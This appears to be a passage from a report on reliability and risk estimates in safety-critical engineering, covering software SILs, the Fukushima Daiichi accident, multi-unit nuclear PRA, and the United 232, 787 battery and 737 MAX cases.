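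A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still need years of service to fly forty million hours, so the evidence would come far too late for certification. The calculation also depends on the initial 90%, which needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but not claims strong enough for the most demanding targets. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise finds that testing before use cannot show the level of safety that avionics requires.

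### Do software SILs predict failure rates?

IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). If these methods work as intended, software developed for SIL 3 should fail about a tenth as often as software developed for SIL 2, in line with the factor of ten between the two levels' failure targets.

Researchers have not established that developing software to a given SIL achieves the corresponding reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what a software SIL implied about the reliability achieved. They found little hard evidence that the standard's recommended practices improve the chances of success. Nobody was collecting figures even on how often properties that engineers had mathematically "proved"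 turned out to be false.

They also argued that the standard links development methods to the wrong kind of claim. Careful design, inspection and proof aim to prevent or remove faults. Their success is a reason to believe that a program has no faults, but it is little evidence of how often the program would fail if one remained. A program with a 99% chance of being fault-free could still fail on one demand in ten if it does contain a fault.

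Service records provide some indirect evidence that careful development can produce very reliable software. Littlewood and colleagues cite a tentative analysis of FAA records that estimated failure rates between 10^-6 and 10^-8 per hour for some avionics software whose failures had led the FAA to order corrections. The estimates for systems without such failures were much lower. The analysis does not show how much of the reliability came from the methods in the standard, or whether a higher grade made any difference.

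Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Software for a continuously operating SIL 2 function should have fewer than 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour. A thousand copies could accumulate the necessary three million failure-free hours in about four months, but would need 34 years for SIL 4. Yet according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software most strongly for validation at SIL 4, even though it also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

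In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some cases, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Results from lower SILs would also show whether moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2 reduces failures at all, but extending the pattern to SIL 4 would still be an extrapolation.

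## Fukushima Daiichi: one flood, many backup systems

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast had six reactors, seven power lines from the grid and 13 emergency diesel generators. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami that followed left only one generator working. Fuel melted in three reactors. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had published a core damage frequency for Unit 1 equivalent to one accident in 26 million years.

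### The power supplies before the tsunami

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the plant's defences in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The seven grid lines were not fully independent. One was out of service for maintenance, six led to the same substation, and up to four shared the same pylons. When one pylon fell, Units 5 and 6 lost both of their lines.

Each unit had at least two diesel generators in case the grid failed, and batteries could run instruments and valves for eight hours or more. Operators could also transfer power among Units 1 to 4 and between Units 5 and 6.

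The ground stood 10 metres above the local sea-level mark at Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres at Units 5 and 6. The earthquake lowered the site by about 0.7 metres, and the water then reached as high as 15.5 metres.

| Equipment | Position | Effect of the tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater pumps, all units | On the shore, at 4 m | Water submerged the motors |
| Six water-cooled generators, Units 1–4 | Basements | Flooded (one was already out of service) |
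| Two air-cooled generators, Units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of a shared building | Stayed dry, but their switchboards in the basement flooded |
| Four water-cooled generators, Units 5 and 6 | Basements | Stayed dry, but lost their cooling water |
| One air-cooled generator, Unit 6 | Ground floor of a separate building | Kept working |
| Batteries, Units 1, 2 and 4 | Basements | Flooded |
| Batteries, Unit 3 | Between basement and ground floor | Stayed dry until they ran down |
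| High-voltage switchgear | Mostly low in the buildings | All got wet except three sets at Unit 6 |

If the 12 available generators had each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 11 would have been about 10^-21. The tsunami disabled 11 by flooding some generators, the switchboards of others and the cooling pumps of the rest. Even if every generator had stayed dry, Units 1 to 5 could not have used the power, because their switchgear was under water.

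The surviving generator needed no seawater, and its switchgear was in a part of Unit 6 that stayed dry. TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s. It chose air cooling because the seawater system had no spare capacity, so that limit was part of the reason Units 5 and 6 were saved.

The IAEA concluded that the emergency generators formally met its safety requirements. The designers had provided for the failure of any single generator, but nobody had done a thorough common cause analysis, which could have revealed the danger of a flood.

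### What happened at each unit

Units 1 to 3 were running when the earthquake struck at 14:46, and Units 4 to 6 were shut down for inspection, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*. The running reactors shut down automatically and all 12 available generators started. About 50 minutes later the tsunami caused a station blackout at Units 1 to 5, meaning they lost AC power from both the grid and the plant's own generators. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, so operators there had almost no lights or instruments. The operators later used car batteries to get a few readings.

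**Unit 1** had two isolation condensers, which could cool the reactor for about ten hours without pumps. Operators had been opening and closing a valve on one of them to avoid cooling the reactor too fast, and both condensers happened to be off when the tsunami arrived. The control circuits were also designed to close the condensers' valves if the circuits lost power, in case a pipe had broken. Investigators could not establish the valves' final positions. The emergency injection pump could not start without battery power, so the reactor lost its cooling almost immediately.

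At Unit 2, operators had started a steam-driven pump before the tsunami. It ran for nearly three days without control power, far longer than engineers would have expected. When it stopped, fire engines could supply water only if operators first lowered the reactor pressure by opening relief valves. These valves needed battery power and compressed gas, and the delay in opening them made the fuel damage worse.

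**Unit 3** still had battery power, and two steam-driven pumps cooled it, one after the other. Early on 13 March the operators stopped the second pump to switch to a fire pump. They could not lower the reactor pressure enough for the fire pump to work, and the batteries were too weak to restart the steam-driven pumps.

**Unit 4** had no fuel in its reactor, but hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed into its building through a shared vent pipe and exploded on 15 March. The explosion made staff fear that the unit's spent fuel pool had boiled dry, and they put great effort into adding water to the pools. Later inspections showed that the water had never dropped to the level of the fuel.

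Units 5 and 6 shared the surviving generator through temporary cables. Staff used portable pumps in place of the flooded ones and brought both reactors to cold shutdown by 20 March.

TEPCO had added connections for fire engines as an extra defence, but using them at high pressure depended on the same batteries as the equipment they were meant to replace.

### Why two other plants escaped

The tsunami was 9.1 metres high at the shore at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's plant a short distance to the south, compared with 13.1 metres at Daiichi. Waves from different parts of the fault reached Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another, which did not happen at Daini. TEPCO had also made some buildings at Daini watertight after a 2002 review, and one of the plant's grid lines kept working. All four reactors at Daini shut down safely.

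The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Daiichi, faced a 13.8-metre tsunami but stood on ground at 14.8 metres. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had relied on historical records, as TEPCO had, and its 1970 estimate of two to three metres was no better than TEPCO's, but it built the plant about 12 metres above that level. TEPCO had chosen lower ground at Daiichi mainly to make it cheaper to pump cooling water from the sea.

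### The tsunami estimates from 1966 to 2011

| Year | Basis | Estimated height at Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record from the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Large earthquake assumed in the trench off Fukushima | Up to 9.3 m at the pumps for Units 1–4, and 15.7 m at the southern end of the site |
| 2008–09 | Model of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m |
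| 2009 | 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| **2011** | **The actual tsunami** | **13.1 m, reaching 15.5 m on the site** |

The Society's method used eight source zones based on past earthquakes. None was in the part of the trench facing Fukushima, because nobody had a record of a large earthquake there. But if such an earthquake happens once in 1,000 years on average, there is a 67% chance that 400 years of records will contain none. The IAEA notes that normal practice was to plan for events as rare as once in 10,000 years, and to compensate for short records by studying similar faults elsewhere. A magnitude 9.5 earthquake had struck Chile in 1960 and a magnitude 9.2 earthquake had struck Alaska in 1964, both on the same Pacific belt as Japan.

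A Japanese government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, thought that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008, TEPCO used this assumption and calculated that the water could reach 15.7 metres. This was close to the height of the actual flood, partly by luck, since the 2011 earthquake was far larger, at magnitude 9. Any wave that rose much above the 10-metre ground could flood the basements, so TEPCO did not need an exact forecast to see the problem.

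TEPCO raised its seawater pumps or their motors to cope with estimates of 5.7 and 6.1 metres. It did nothing to protect the plant against the higher figures while it studied them further. In 2009 it asked the Society to review the source zones, and in August 2010 it set up an internal working group. TEPCO argued that there was no record of a large earthquake off Fukushima, that other companies used the same method, and that the evidence on the Jogan tsunami was incomplete. These were reasonable grounds for doubting the 15.7-metre figure but weaker grounds for leaving the switchboards in the basement, since sealing doors or moving equipment would not have required scientists to agree on the height of the wave.

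TEPCO also had direct evidence that its generators were vulnerable to flooding. In 1991 a corroded pipe in the basement at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of seawater an hour and flooded a generator room. The IAEA considers that, given that event, analysts should have estimated the frequency of flooding in the electrical rooms as at least one in 1,000 per reactor-year.

### What the investigations concluded

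The Japanese parliament's independent commission, NAIIC, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that could have been foreseen and prevented. It found that regulators and TEPCO's managers had "deliberately postponed" decisions, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). According to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator as "regulatory capture".

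The IAEA's account gives more weight to assumptions that most Japanese experts shared. The regulator knew about the tsunami reassessments but never asked for them or formally reviewed them. Its 2006 request for new earthquake studies did not specifically mention tsunamis, and the companies planned to complete the tsunami part by 2016. INPO (2012), the American industry body, found that the wider nuclear industry had also been unprepared.

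Investigators also disagreed about whether the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The parliamentary commission suspected that it had. The IAEA rejected this because records showed that the generators stopped immediately after the seawater pumps failed, and because it found no sign of a serious pipe break.

In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives on charges of professional negligence. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof of fault than an accident investigation does, so the acquittal does not contradict the finding that TEPCO should have acted.

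### What the published risk figures left out

TEPCO reported these core damage frequencies in its safety reviews:

| Unit | Year of review | Core damage per year | Equivalent to once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 | 3.9 × 10^-8 | 26 million years |
| 2 | 2001 | 9.9 × 10^-8 | 10 million years |
| 3 | 2006 | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 8 million years |
| 4 | 2008 | 1.6 × 10^-7 | 6 million years |

The calculations covered only failures that began with the plant's own equipment or a short loss of grid power. They left out fires, earthquakes, tsunamis, floods inside the buildings and accidents at more than one unit. Japanese rules did not require analysts to include any of these. TEPCO said it had not assessed the tsunami risk because the uncertainties were large and there was no established method.

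In 2006, TEPCO engineers tested a probabilistic method and estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 metres at Daiichi with a frequency of 10^-5 to 10^-6 per year. TEPCO could have used this figure, but treated it as a test of the method rather than a real estimate. If such a wave would almost certainly melt the fuel, the estimate implies a core damage frequency about 26 to 260 times the one TEPCO later published for Unit 1.

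The analysts also assumed that the grid had a 95% chance of returning within 30 minutes and that a neighbouring unit could supply power. Suppose a unit loses its own power once in 100,000 years and its neighbour is unable to supply power one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the unit has a station blackout with no power from its neighbour once in 10 million years. If half of the power losses come from events that also disable the neighbour, the frequency rises about 50-fold, to once in 200,000 years.

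TEPCO's results were at least 100 times lower than those for similar reactors elsewhere. The IAEA says this difference should have prompted an investigation.

### Portable equipment and new flood estimates

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of AC power at every reactor on a site. The industry's response, called FLEX, combines protected equipment at the plant with portable pumps and generators, some of which can come from regional depots. This equipment is meant to restore power or cooling whatever caused the loss, so it is useful even when nobody predicted the cause.

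Portable equipment can still share a weakness with the equipment it replaces. A flood might block the road or damage the points where staff connect the hoses. Wishart (2026) warns in *Multi-Unit Risk Analysis* that several units may need the same portable equipment at once, so a supply adequate for one reactor may be too small for the site.

The NRC also asked every plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards. Its staff proposed requiring plants to protect the portable equipment against the new, often higher, estimates. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop this requirement and decide case by case. The majority considered it unnecessary for adequate protection, while the dissenters objected that the decision let plants prepare for smaller floods than they now knew to be possible.

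### Calculating the risk for a whole site

Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, calculated how often both reactors at a two-unit American site would suffer core damage. Their figures show how results for individual units can mislead:

1. Each reactor has a core damage frequency of 1.25 × 10^-4 per year of operation.
2. If the two were independent, the chance that both would suffer core damage in the same year would be (1.25 × 10^-4)², or 1.6 × 10^-8.
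3. The analysts traced shared causes and got 1.3 × 10^-5, about 830 times higher.
4. If one reactor suffers core damage, there is therefore about a 10% chance that the other does too.

Adding the two units' frequencies gives 2.5 × 10^-4, close to the correct 2.4 × 10^-4 for an accident at one reactor or both. But about one accident in 18 would involve both reactors, and this cannot be worked out from the sum. In those accidents, neither reactor could help the other and staff would have to divide their attention.

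The strength of the dependence varies with the cause:

| Event affecting both reactors | Frequency per year | Chance that both cores suffer damage |
|---|---|---|
| Regional grid failure | 6.2 × 10^-3 | 0.02% |
| Loss of cooling water supply | 3.5 × 10^-5 | 9% |
| Earthquake of 0.3 to 0.5 g | 2.2 × 10^-4 | 0.06% |
| Earthquake of 0.7 to 0.9 g | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 14% |
| Earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 g | 1.9 × 10^-6 | 90% |

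Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. Earthquakes account for 53% of the double accidents. A single beta factor would hide how much the dependence between the two reactors varies, from almost none in a grid failure to almost complete in a very strong earthquake.

Data on failures that affect two units are scarce, so the results depend partly on judgement. The analysts assumed that most common-cause failures within one reactor would also affect the other reactor 20% of the time. For very large groups of similar parts they used 100%, and they generally assumed that an earthquake would break matching equipment at both units. They consider these values cautious. The calculation covers only reactors in operation and describes the plant as it was in 2012, before FLEX. External flooding is not among the shared events in their results, so another site could have a very different total.

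### The positions of the IAEA, the NRC and Japan

The IAEA published a detailed method in *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023). Its revised safety guide, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, now covers accidents at several units and in spent fuel pools.

In May 2026 the NRC completed its own study with a draft summary, *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)*. The agency has not made such studies compulsory for existing plants, and engineering societies are still writing a standard for them. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), which represents the industry, argues that the study confirms the plants' safety and gives no basis for new requirements. The claim about safety is generous, since the study's single-reactor figure is slightly above the NRC's benchmark of 10^-4, although newer equipment should have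 reduced the risk.

The NRC is also proposing its largest revision of reactor licensing in decades. The changes would apply to both existing and new plants, as gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. Under NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the frequency of an initiating event would determine whether it belongs in the design basis, the set of events a plant must be built to withstand. This could direct money to the most likely dangers, but it would also make the frequency estimate more important. At Daiichi, that estimate depended on whether analysts allowed for an earthquake in one stretch of the trench.

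Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Since 2013, operators have had to reassess the tsunami hazard at their plants and prepare for severe accidents before restarting reactors, and the regulator can apply new requirements to old reactors. The government has since become more favourable to nuclear power, and in its February 2025 energy plan it dropped the aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. A law that took full effect in June 2025 lets some reactors operate beyond 60 years by not counting time spent shut down for safety reviews, but it requires regular checks on ageing after 30 years.

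### Predicted and observed core damage

Commercial power reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five reactors are usually counted as having had severe core damage, in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. The rate is 2.5 × 10^-4 per reactor-year if each reactor counts separately, or 1.5 × 10^-4 if each accident counts once. Including partial fuel melting at some early reactors would raise both figures.

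At an average rate of 10^-4 accidents per reactor-year, we would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, with a 32% chance of three or more. At 10^-5, the chance of three or more would be only about 0.1%. The record therefore fits the NRC's benchmark reasonably well, but is hard to reconcile with claims that the world's reactors have averaged 10^-5 or better.

Defenders of PRA object that this comparison mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl had a design that Western regulators would not have licensed, and the owners of other plants made changes after Three Mile Island. The Fukushima calculations also excluded tsunamis, so the accident did not disprove a prediction about them. A modern plant with a full-scope PRA could well be safer than the historical average.

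Critics reply that each accident looks exceptional once engineers know its cause. Downer has argued that experts protect confidence in risk calculations by treating each failure as irrelevant to other plants or already corrected. Excluding past accidents on these grounds would make the accident rate look low even if new causes kept appearing. TEPCO's figures formally covered only certain causes, but Japanese authorities used such results to support the view that the overall risk was low.

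The historical rate is a fair check on claims about the industry as a whole, but a poor estimate for any particular reactor. It also cannot yet show whether the changes since 2011 have worked. There have been roughly 6,000 reactor-years of operation since Fukushima without another core melt. By Ladkin's rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 5 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, an upper limit that is still above the historical average.

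## Three aircraft cases: United 232, the 787 batteries and the 737 MAX

Aviation's methods for keeping catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours have failed in at least three ways. In 1989 an engine on a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose pipes ran close together in the tail. In 2013 two Boeing 787 batteries failed within ten days, after Boeing had wrongly assumed that one overheating cell would not set off the next. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed when software acted on false sensor data. Boeing had underrated the severity of that malfunction because it expected pilots to correct it.

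### United 232: three hydraulic systems in one tail

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet when the front fan of its tail engine burst. The flight controls stopped working. A training pilot travelling as a passenger helped the crew steer for 44 minutes by varying the power of the two wing engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

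*United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, traces how the aircraft was damaged. Pilots could not move the DC-10's large control surfaces by muscle power, so the aircraft depended on hydraulic pressure. It had three hydraulic systems with separate fluid, each driven by a different engine, and any one was enough to fly and land. But all three had to reach the elevators, the surfaces on the tailplane that raise and lower the nose.

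| System | Route in the tail | How it lost its fluid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Along the front beam of the tailplane | Engine fragments cut its pipes in the right tailplane |
| 2 | From the tail engine along the rear beam | The bursting engine tore off its own pump and hoses |
| 3 | Along the rear beam | Engine fragments cut its pressure pipe in the right tailplane |

Each hydraulic system had a reserve pump, and the crew started an emergency generator to drive another, but the pumps were useless without fluid. The designers had considered engine fragments and kept some pipes away from their most likely paths. According to the FAA's *United Airlines Flight 232, N1819U*, the systems were functionally isolated but physically close because there was little space in the tail. Zonal safety analysis is meant to find separate systems that are vulnerable because they are close together.

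Hydraulic systems that share a location can be far more likely to fail together than independent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three systems fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on one flight in a trillion. If the tail engine bursts on one flight in ten million and cuts all three systems one time in ten, they will fail together on one flight in 100 million, which is 10,000 times as often. Better pumps and pipes would hardly change that figure because the burst would still cut all three systems.

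### What the rules required of the DC-10

The FAA certified the DC-10 in 1971 under rules that no single engine failure should jeopardise safe operation. A special condition from January 1970 also required the design to minimise hazardous damage from a burst engine. Douglas replied that July that the chance of one engine or system failure harming the others was "extremely remote", and the FAA accepted this 16 days later. At the time, neither the FAA nor the industry had published guidance on how large engine fragments might be or how widely they would spread. The FAA circulated such guidance internally in 1975 and published it in 1988.

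The engine rules required the casing to contain a broken blade but not a broken fan disk, the heavy hub that holds the blades, because a casing strong enough to hold a broken disk would be impractical. The rules relied instead on the disk never failing. Yet the NTSB cites 52 disk failures of various kinds on airliners between 1976 and 1983, 15 of which caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft.

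Douglas, the FAA and United all considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems too unlikely to need an emergency procedure. The day after the crash, an outside safety expert told the Los Angeles Times that design engineers expected such a loss about once in 300 years (*Fear of Flying*). That figure makes sense only for a whole fleet, because for a single aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year it would mean about 10^-6 per hour, a thousand times today's limit for a catastrophic failure.

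There had been several warnings:

- In 1971 a Boeing 747 hit runway lights in San Francisco and lost three of its four hydraulic systems.
- In 1973 an engine fan disintegrated on another DC-10 and damaged two of its three systems.
- In 1981 the fan of a Lockheed L-1011's tail engine came loose and disabled three of four.
- In 1985 a pressure bulkhead burst on a Japan Airlines 747 and destroyed all four, and more than 500 people died.

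An analyst who treated these events as precursors, as nuclear analysts did after Three Mile Island, could not have called the loss of every system extremely remote.

### Six inspections and one new valve

The fan disk had contained a flaw since its manufacture in 1971. A crack grew from the flaw over 15,503 flights, while inspectors checked the disk six times with fluorescent dye. At the last check, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was about half an inch long. The NTSB believed a proper inspection should have found it. The inspector may have missed it because the disk hung from a cable that hid part of the central hole, or because cracks rarely appeared there.

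All six inspections used the same method, and five took place in the same workshop, so they were not six independent chances to find a crack. A weakness in the procedure could have affected several of them. The NTSB recommended more automation and a second inspector for critical parts.

After the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to fit a valve in hydraulic system 3, ahead of the tail. If the fluid level drops too far, the valve closes and keeps the remaining fluid for the wings and other equipment. Pilots then have some roll control and can adjust the tailplane at half speed. An engine failure can still cut all three systems in the tail, but the valve stops the cut from emptying all three.

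The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind and wanted research into backups with a different source of power. It also concluded that training would not have helped, because experienced pilots who tried the flight in a simulator could not reliably land. The crew had done far better than anyone could reasonably expect, but designers could not count on such skill as a backup.

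### The 787 batteries: two events in 52,000 hours

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded US-registered 787s until Boeing had modified the batteries.

Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would overheat and vent about once in 10 million flight hours, as the NTSB reported in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when it had its second such event. If the estimate was right, the expected number of events in that time was

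m = 52,000 × 10^-7 = 0.0052.

If events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of two or more is

P = 1 − e^(-m)(1 + m) ≈ m²/2 ≈ 1.35 × 10^-5,

or about 1 in 74,000. People tend to notice the estimates that fail, but this doesn't explain the result. Even if the 787's safety case had contained 1,000 such estimates, the chance that bad luck alone would make any of them look this wrong is only a little over 1%.

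The observed rate was 3.8 × 10^-5 per hour, about 385 times the estimate. Two events are too few to measure the rate precisely, but with 95% confidence it was above 7 × 10^-6 per hour, still about 70 times the estimate.

### The wrong population and the wrong failure model

The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa of Japan, based its failure rate on about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. The sample may have been large enough. Each 787 had two of these batteries with eight cells each, so a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour for the aircraft is about 6 × 10^-9 per hour for each cell. By Ladkin's rule, 14,000 cells in continuous use could demonstrate that rate in about four years.

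However, the cells in an aircraft face changes in altitude and must supply very high currents to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The NTSB found no documented comparison between these conditions and those in industry. A long record without failures is weak evidence that equipment will be reliable under different stresses.

Boeing made a more serious mistake about what would happen after a cell failed. It classed venting with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of 10^-9 per hour, and venting without fire as hazardous, with a limit of 10^-7. It believed only overcharging could cause a fire, so it added strong protection against overcharging. Boeing assumed a short circuit inside a cell would make that cell vent smoke but would not affect the other cells. The fault tree therefore had no path from one short circuit to a burning battery.

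The main evidence for this assumption was a single test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery. The cell released smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. The test had several weaknesses:

- GS Yuasa used an early version of the battery, whose design later changed.
- The battery was cooler than its maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C).
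- Its case was not electrically grounded, as it would be on the aircraft.
- There was no repeat to show whether the result was typical.

After the incidents, Japanese investigators performed the nail test on three batteries. Overheating spread in the two they had connected and grounded as on the aircraft, but not in the ungrounded one. In a US test of an ungrounded battery at 158°F, overheating also spread, reaching every cell. One cell's failure could therefore make its neighbours fail, but Boeing's calculation had in effect given this cascade a probability of zero.

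The temperature limit was also wrong. Boeing had used the limit for older nickel-cadmium batteries, but tests showed that these lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144°F (62°C). In simulated engine starts, one cell reached 315°F (157°C) near a rivet, but the battery's sensors were elsewhere and recorded a lower temperature.

Earlier failures could have prompted more tests. A development battery caused a fire at a supplier's building in 2006, possibly after an internal short circuit. In 2009 one cell overheated during a test of the electrical system, and the failure did not spread. The engineers had not designed that test to examine Boeing's assumption, though the result may have seemed to support it.

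Boeing modified the battery to make an internal short circuit less likely and put insulation between the cells. It also enclosed each battery in a steel box vented to the outside, so that the aircraft should survive even if every cell burns. The safety of the new design therefore depends much less on an accurate estimate of the failure rate. A joint FAA and Boeing review in 2014 found that the 787 was "soundly designed" and met its intended level of safety. This may be fair for the aircraft as a whole, but the original battery clearly did not meet its target.

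### The 737 MAX: pilots as the backup

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high.

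On both Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a single sensor gave a falsely high angle-of-attack reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The rating depended on pilots recognising the movement, pulling back on the controls, adjusting the tailplane and, if necessary, switching off its motor. Boeing followed guidance that allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

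This classification also explains why MCAS could use a single sensor. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, and the probability limit for a major condition is 10^-5 per flight hour instead of 10^-9. The design would have been unacceptable under a catastrophic rating, however reliable the sensor was. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight and did not compare its reading with the other's. A Boeing engineer asked in a 2015 email whether this made MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure.

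If a sensor falsely reports a high angle of attack once in 100,000 flight hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 can fail to recover if crashes from this cause are to stay below 10^-9 per hour. That is very demanding for crews who may be facing the problem for the first time. Boeing had obtained the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so before the first crash, the crews who were supposed to correct it did not know it existed.

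The pilots were not an independent backup either, because the false reading that triggered MCAS also confused them by setting off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tailplane but not the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face these other alerts. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB concluded that the combination did not prompt the accident pilots to perform the correct procedure immediately.

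The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but that crew recovered with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Two of the three crews who faced the fault therefore crashed. If only one crew in 1,000 would fail, the chance of at least two failures among three would be about three in a million. The second crash happened after the FAA had reminded pilots of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew switched off the tailplane's motor but could not turn the manual wheel enough at high speed.

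### How MCAS changed after its assessment

Boeing originally designed MCAS for a rare manoeuvre at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also needed help at low speed, and Boeing expanded the system in 2016:

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which it could act | High | High and low |
| Conditions needed | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
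| Largest tailplane movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |

The original version of MCAS activated only when two different measurements agreed, like an AND gate. After the revision, one false measurement could activate it, and each activation could move the tailplane about four times as far.

Boeing tested the revised version in a simulator and judged it no more dangerous than the original, partly because the same tailplane movement has less effect at low speed. Boeing kept the "major" rating and did not update the safety analysis it had sent to the FAA. It also treated repeated activations as no worse than one because it expected pilots to undo each movement before the next, but on Flight 610 MCAS activated more than 20 times.

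### Delegated review and lost knowledge

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work. Since 2009, Boeing employees called authorised representatives have been able to approve certain tests and reports on the FAA's behalf, although only the FAA can certify a type of aircraft. This gives the FAA access to specialists it would struggle to employ. But the representatives work for the company whose designs they review, and they may share its assumptions.

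Boeing's representatives and FAA engineers both reviewed the 787 battery's safety assessment but missed an assumption it did not state, that overheating would stay within one cell. Responsibility also passed through several companies, because Boeing had hired the French company Thales to supply the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa for the battery. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had audited GS Yuasa before the incidents. The FAA had not selected the company for evaluation because it considered the battery redundant and therefore not critical.

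The FAA delegated more of its work on the MAX as the project advanced, eventually including the review of MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had been expanded, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, also found that separate groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its full implications hard to see.

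### Boeing's, the FAA's and the investigators' accounts

Boeing said in 2019 that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS during certification, and that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry practice. The FAA said it had used its normal certification process. Both statements can be true even if nobody properly assessed the revised system, because FAA pilots could test MCAS without the agency's engineers learning that the written analysis was out of date.

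Later that year, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had made mistakes. In 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training group about how MCAS worked. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Deliberate concealment may explain part of the loss of knowledge, but the single sensor and the unrealistic simulator tests were design and assessment decisions.

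Investigators put different weight on the crews' actions. Indonesia's report on Flight 610 listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records. Ethiopia's report concentrated on MCAS, and the NTSB objected that it included too little about the crew's performance. The NTSB nevertheless considered Boeing's assumptions a problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the pilot behaviour assumed in certification and what the crews actually did when several alarms sounded at once. A designer who counts on pilots as a backup has to allow for ordinary mistakes, so a crew's mistakes do not show that the designer's assumptions about pilots were sound.

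After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that an unmodified MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. If 4,800 aircraft each flew 100,000 hours, that would be about 3 × 10^-8 accidents per hour, 30 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came about three months later.

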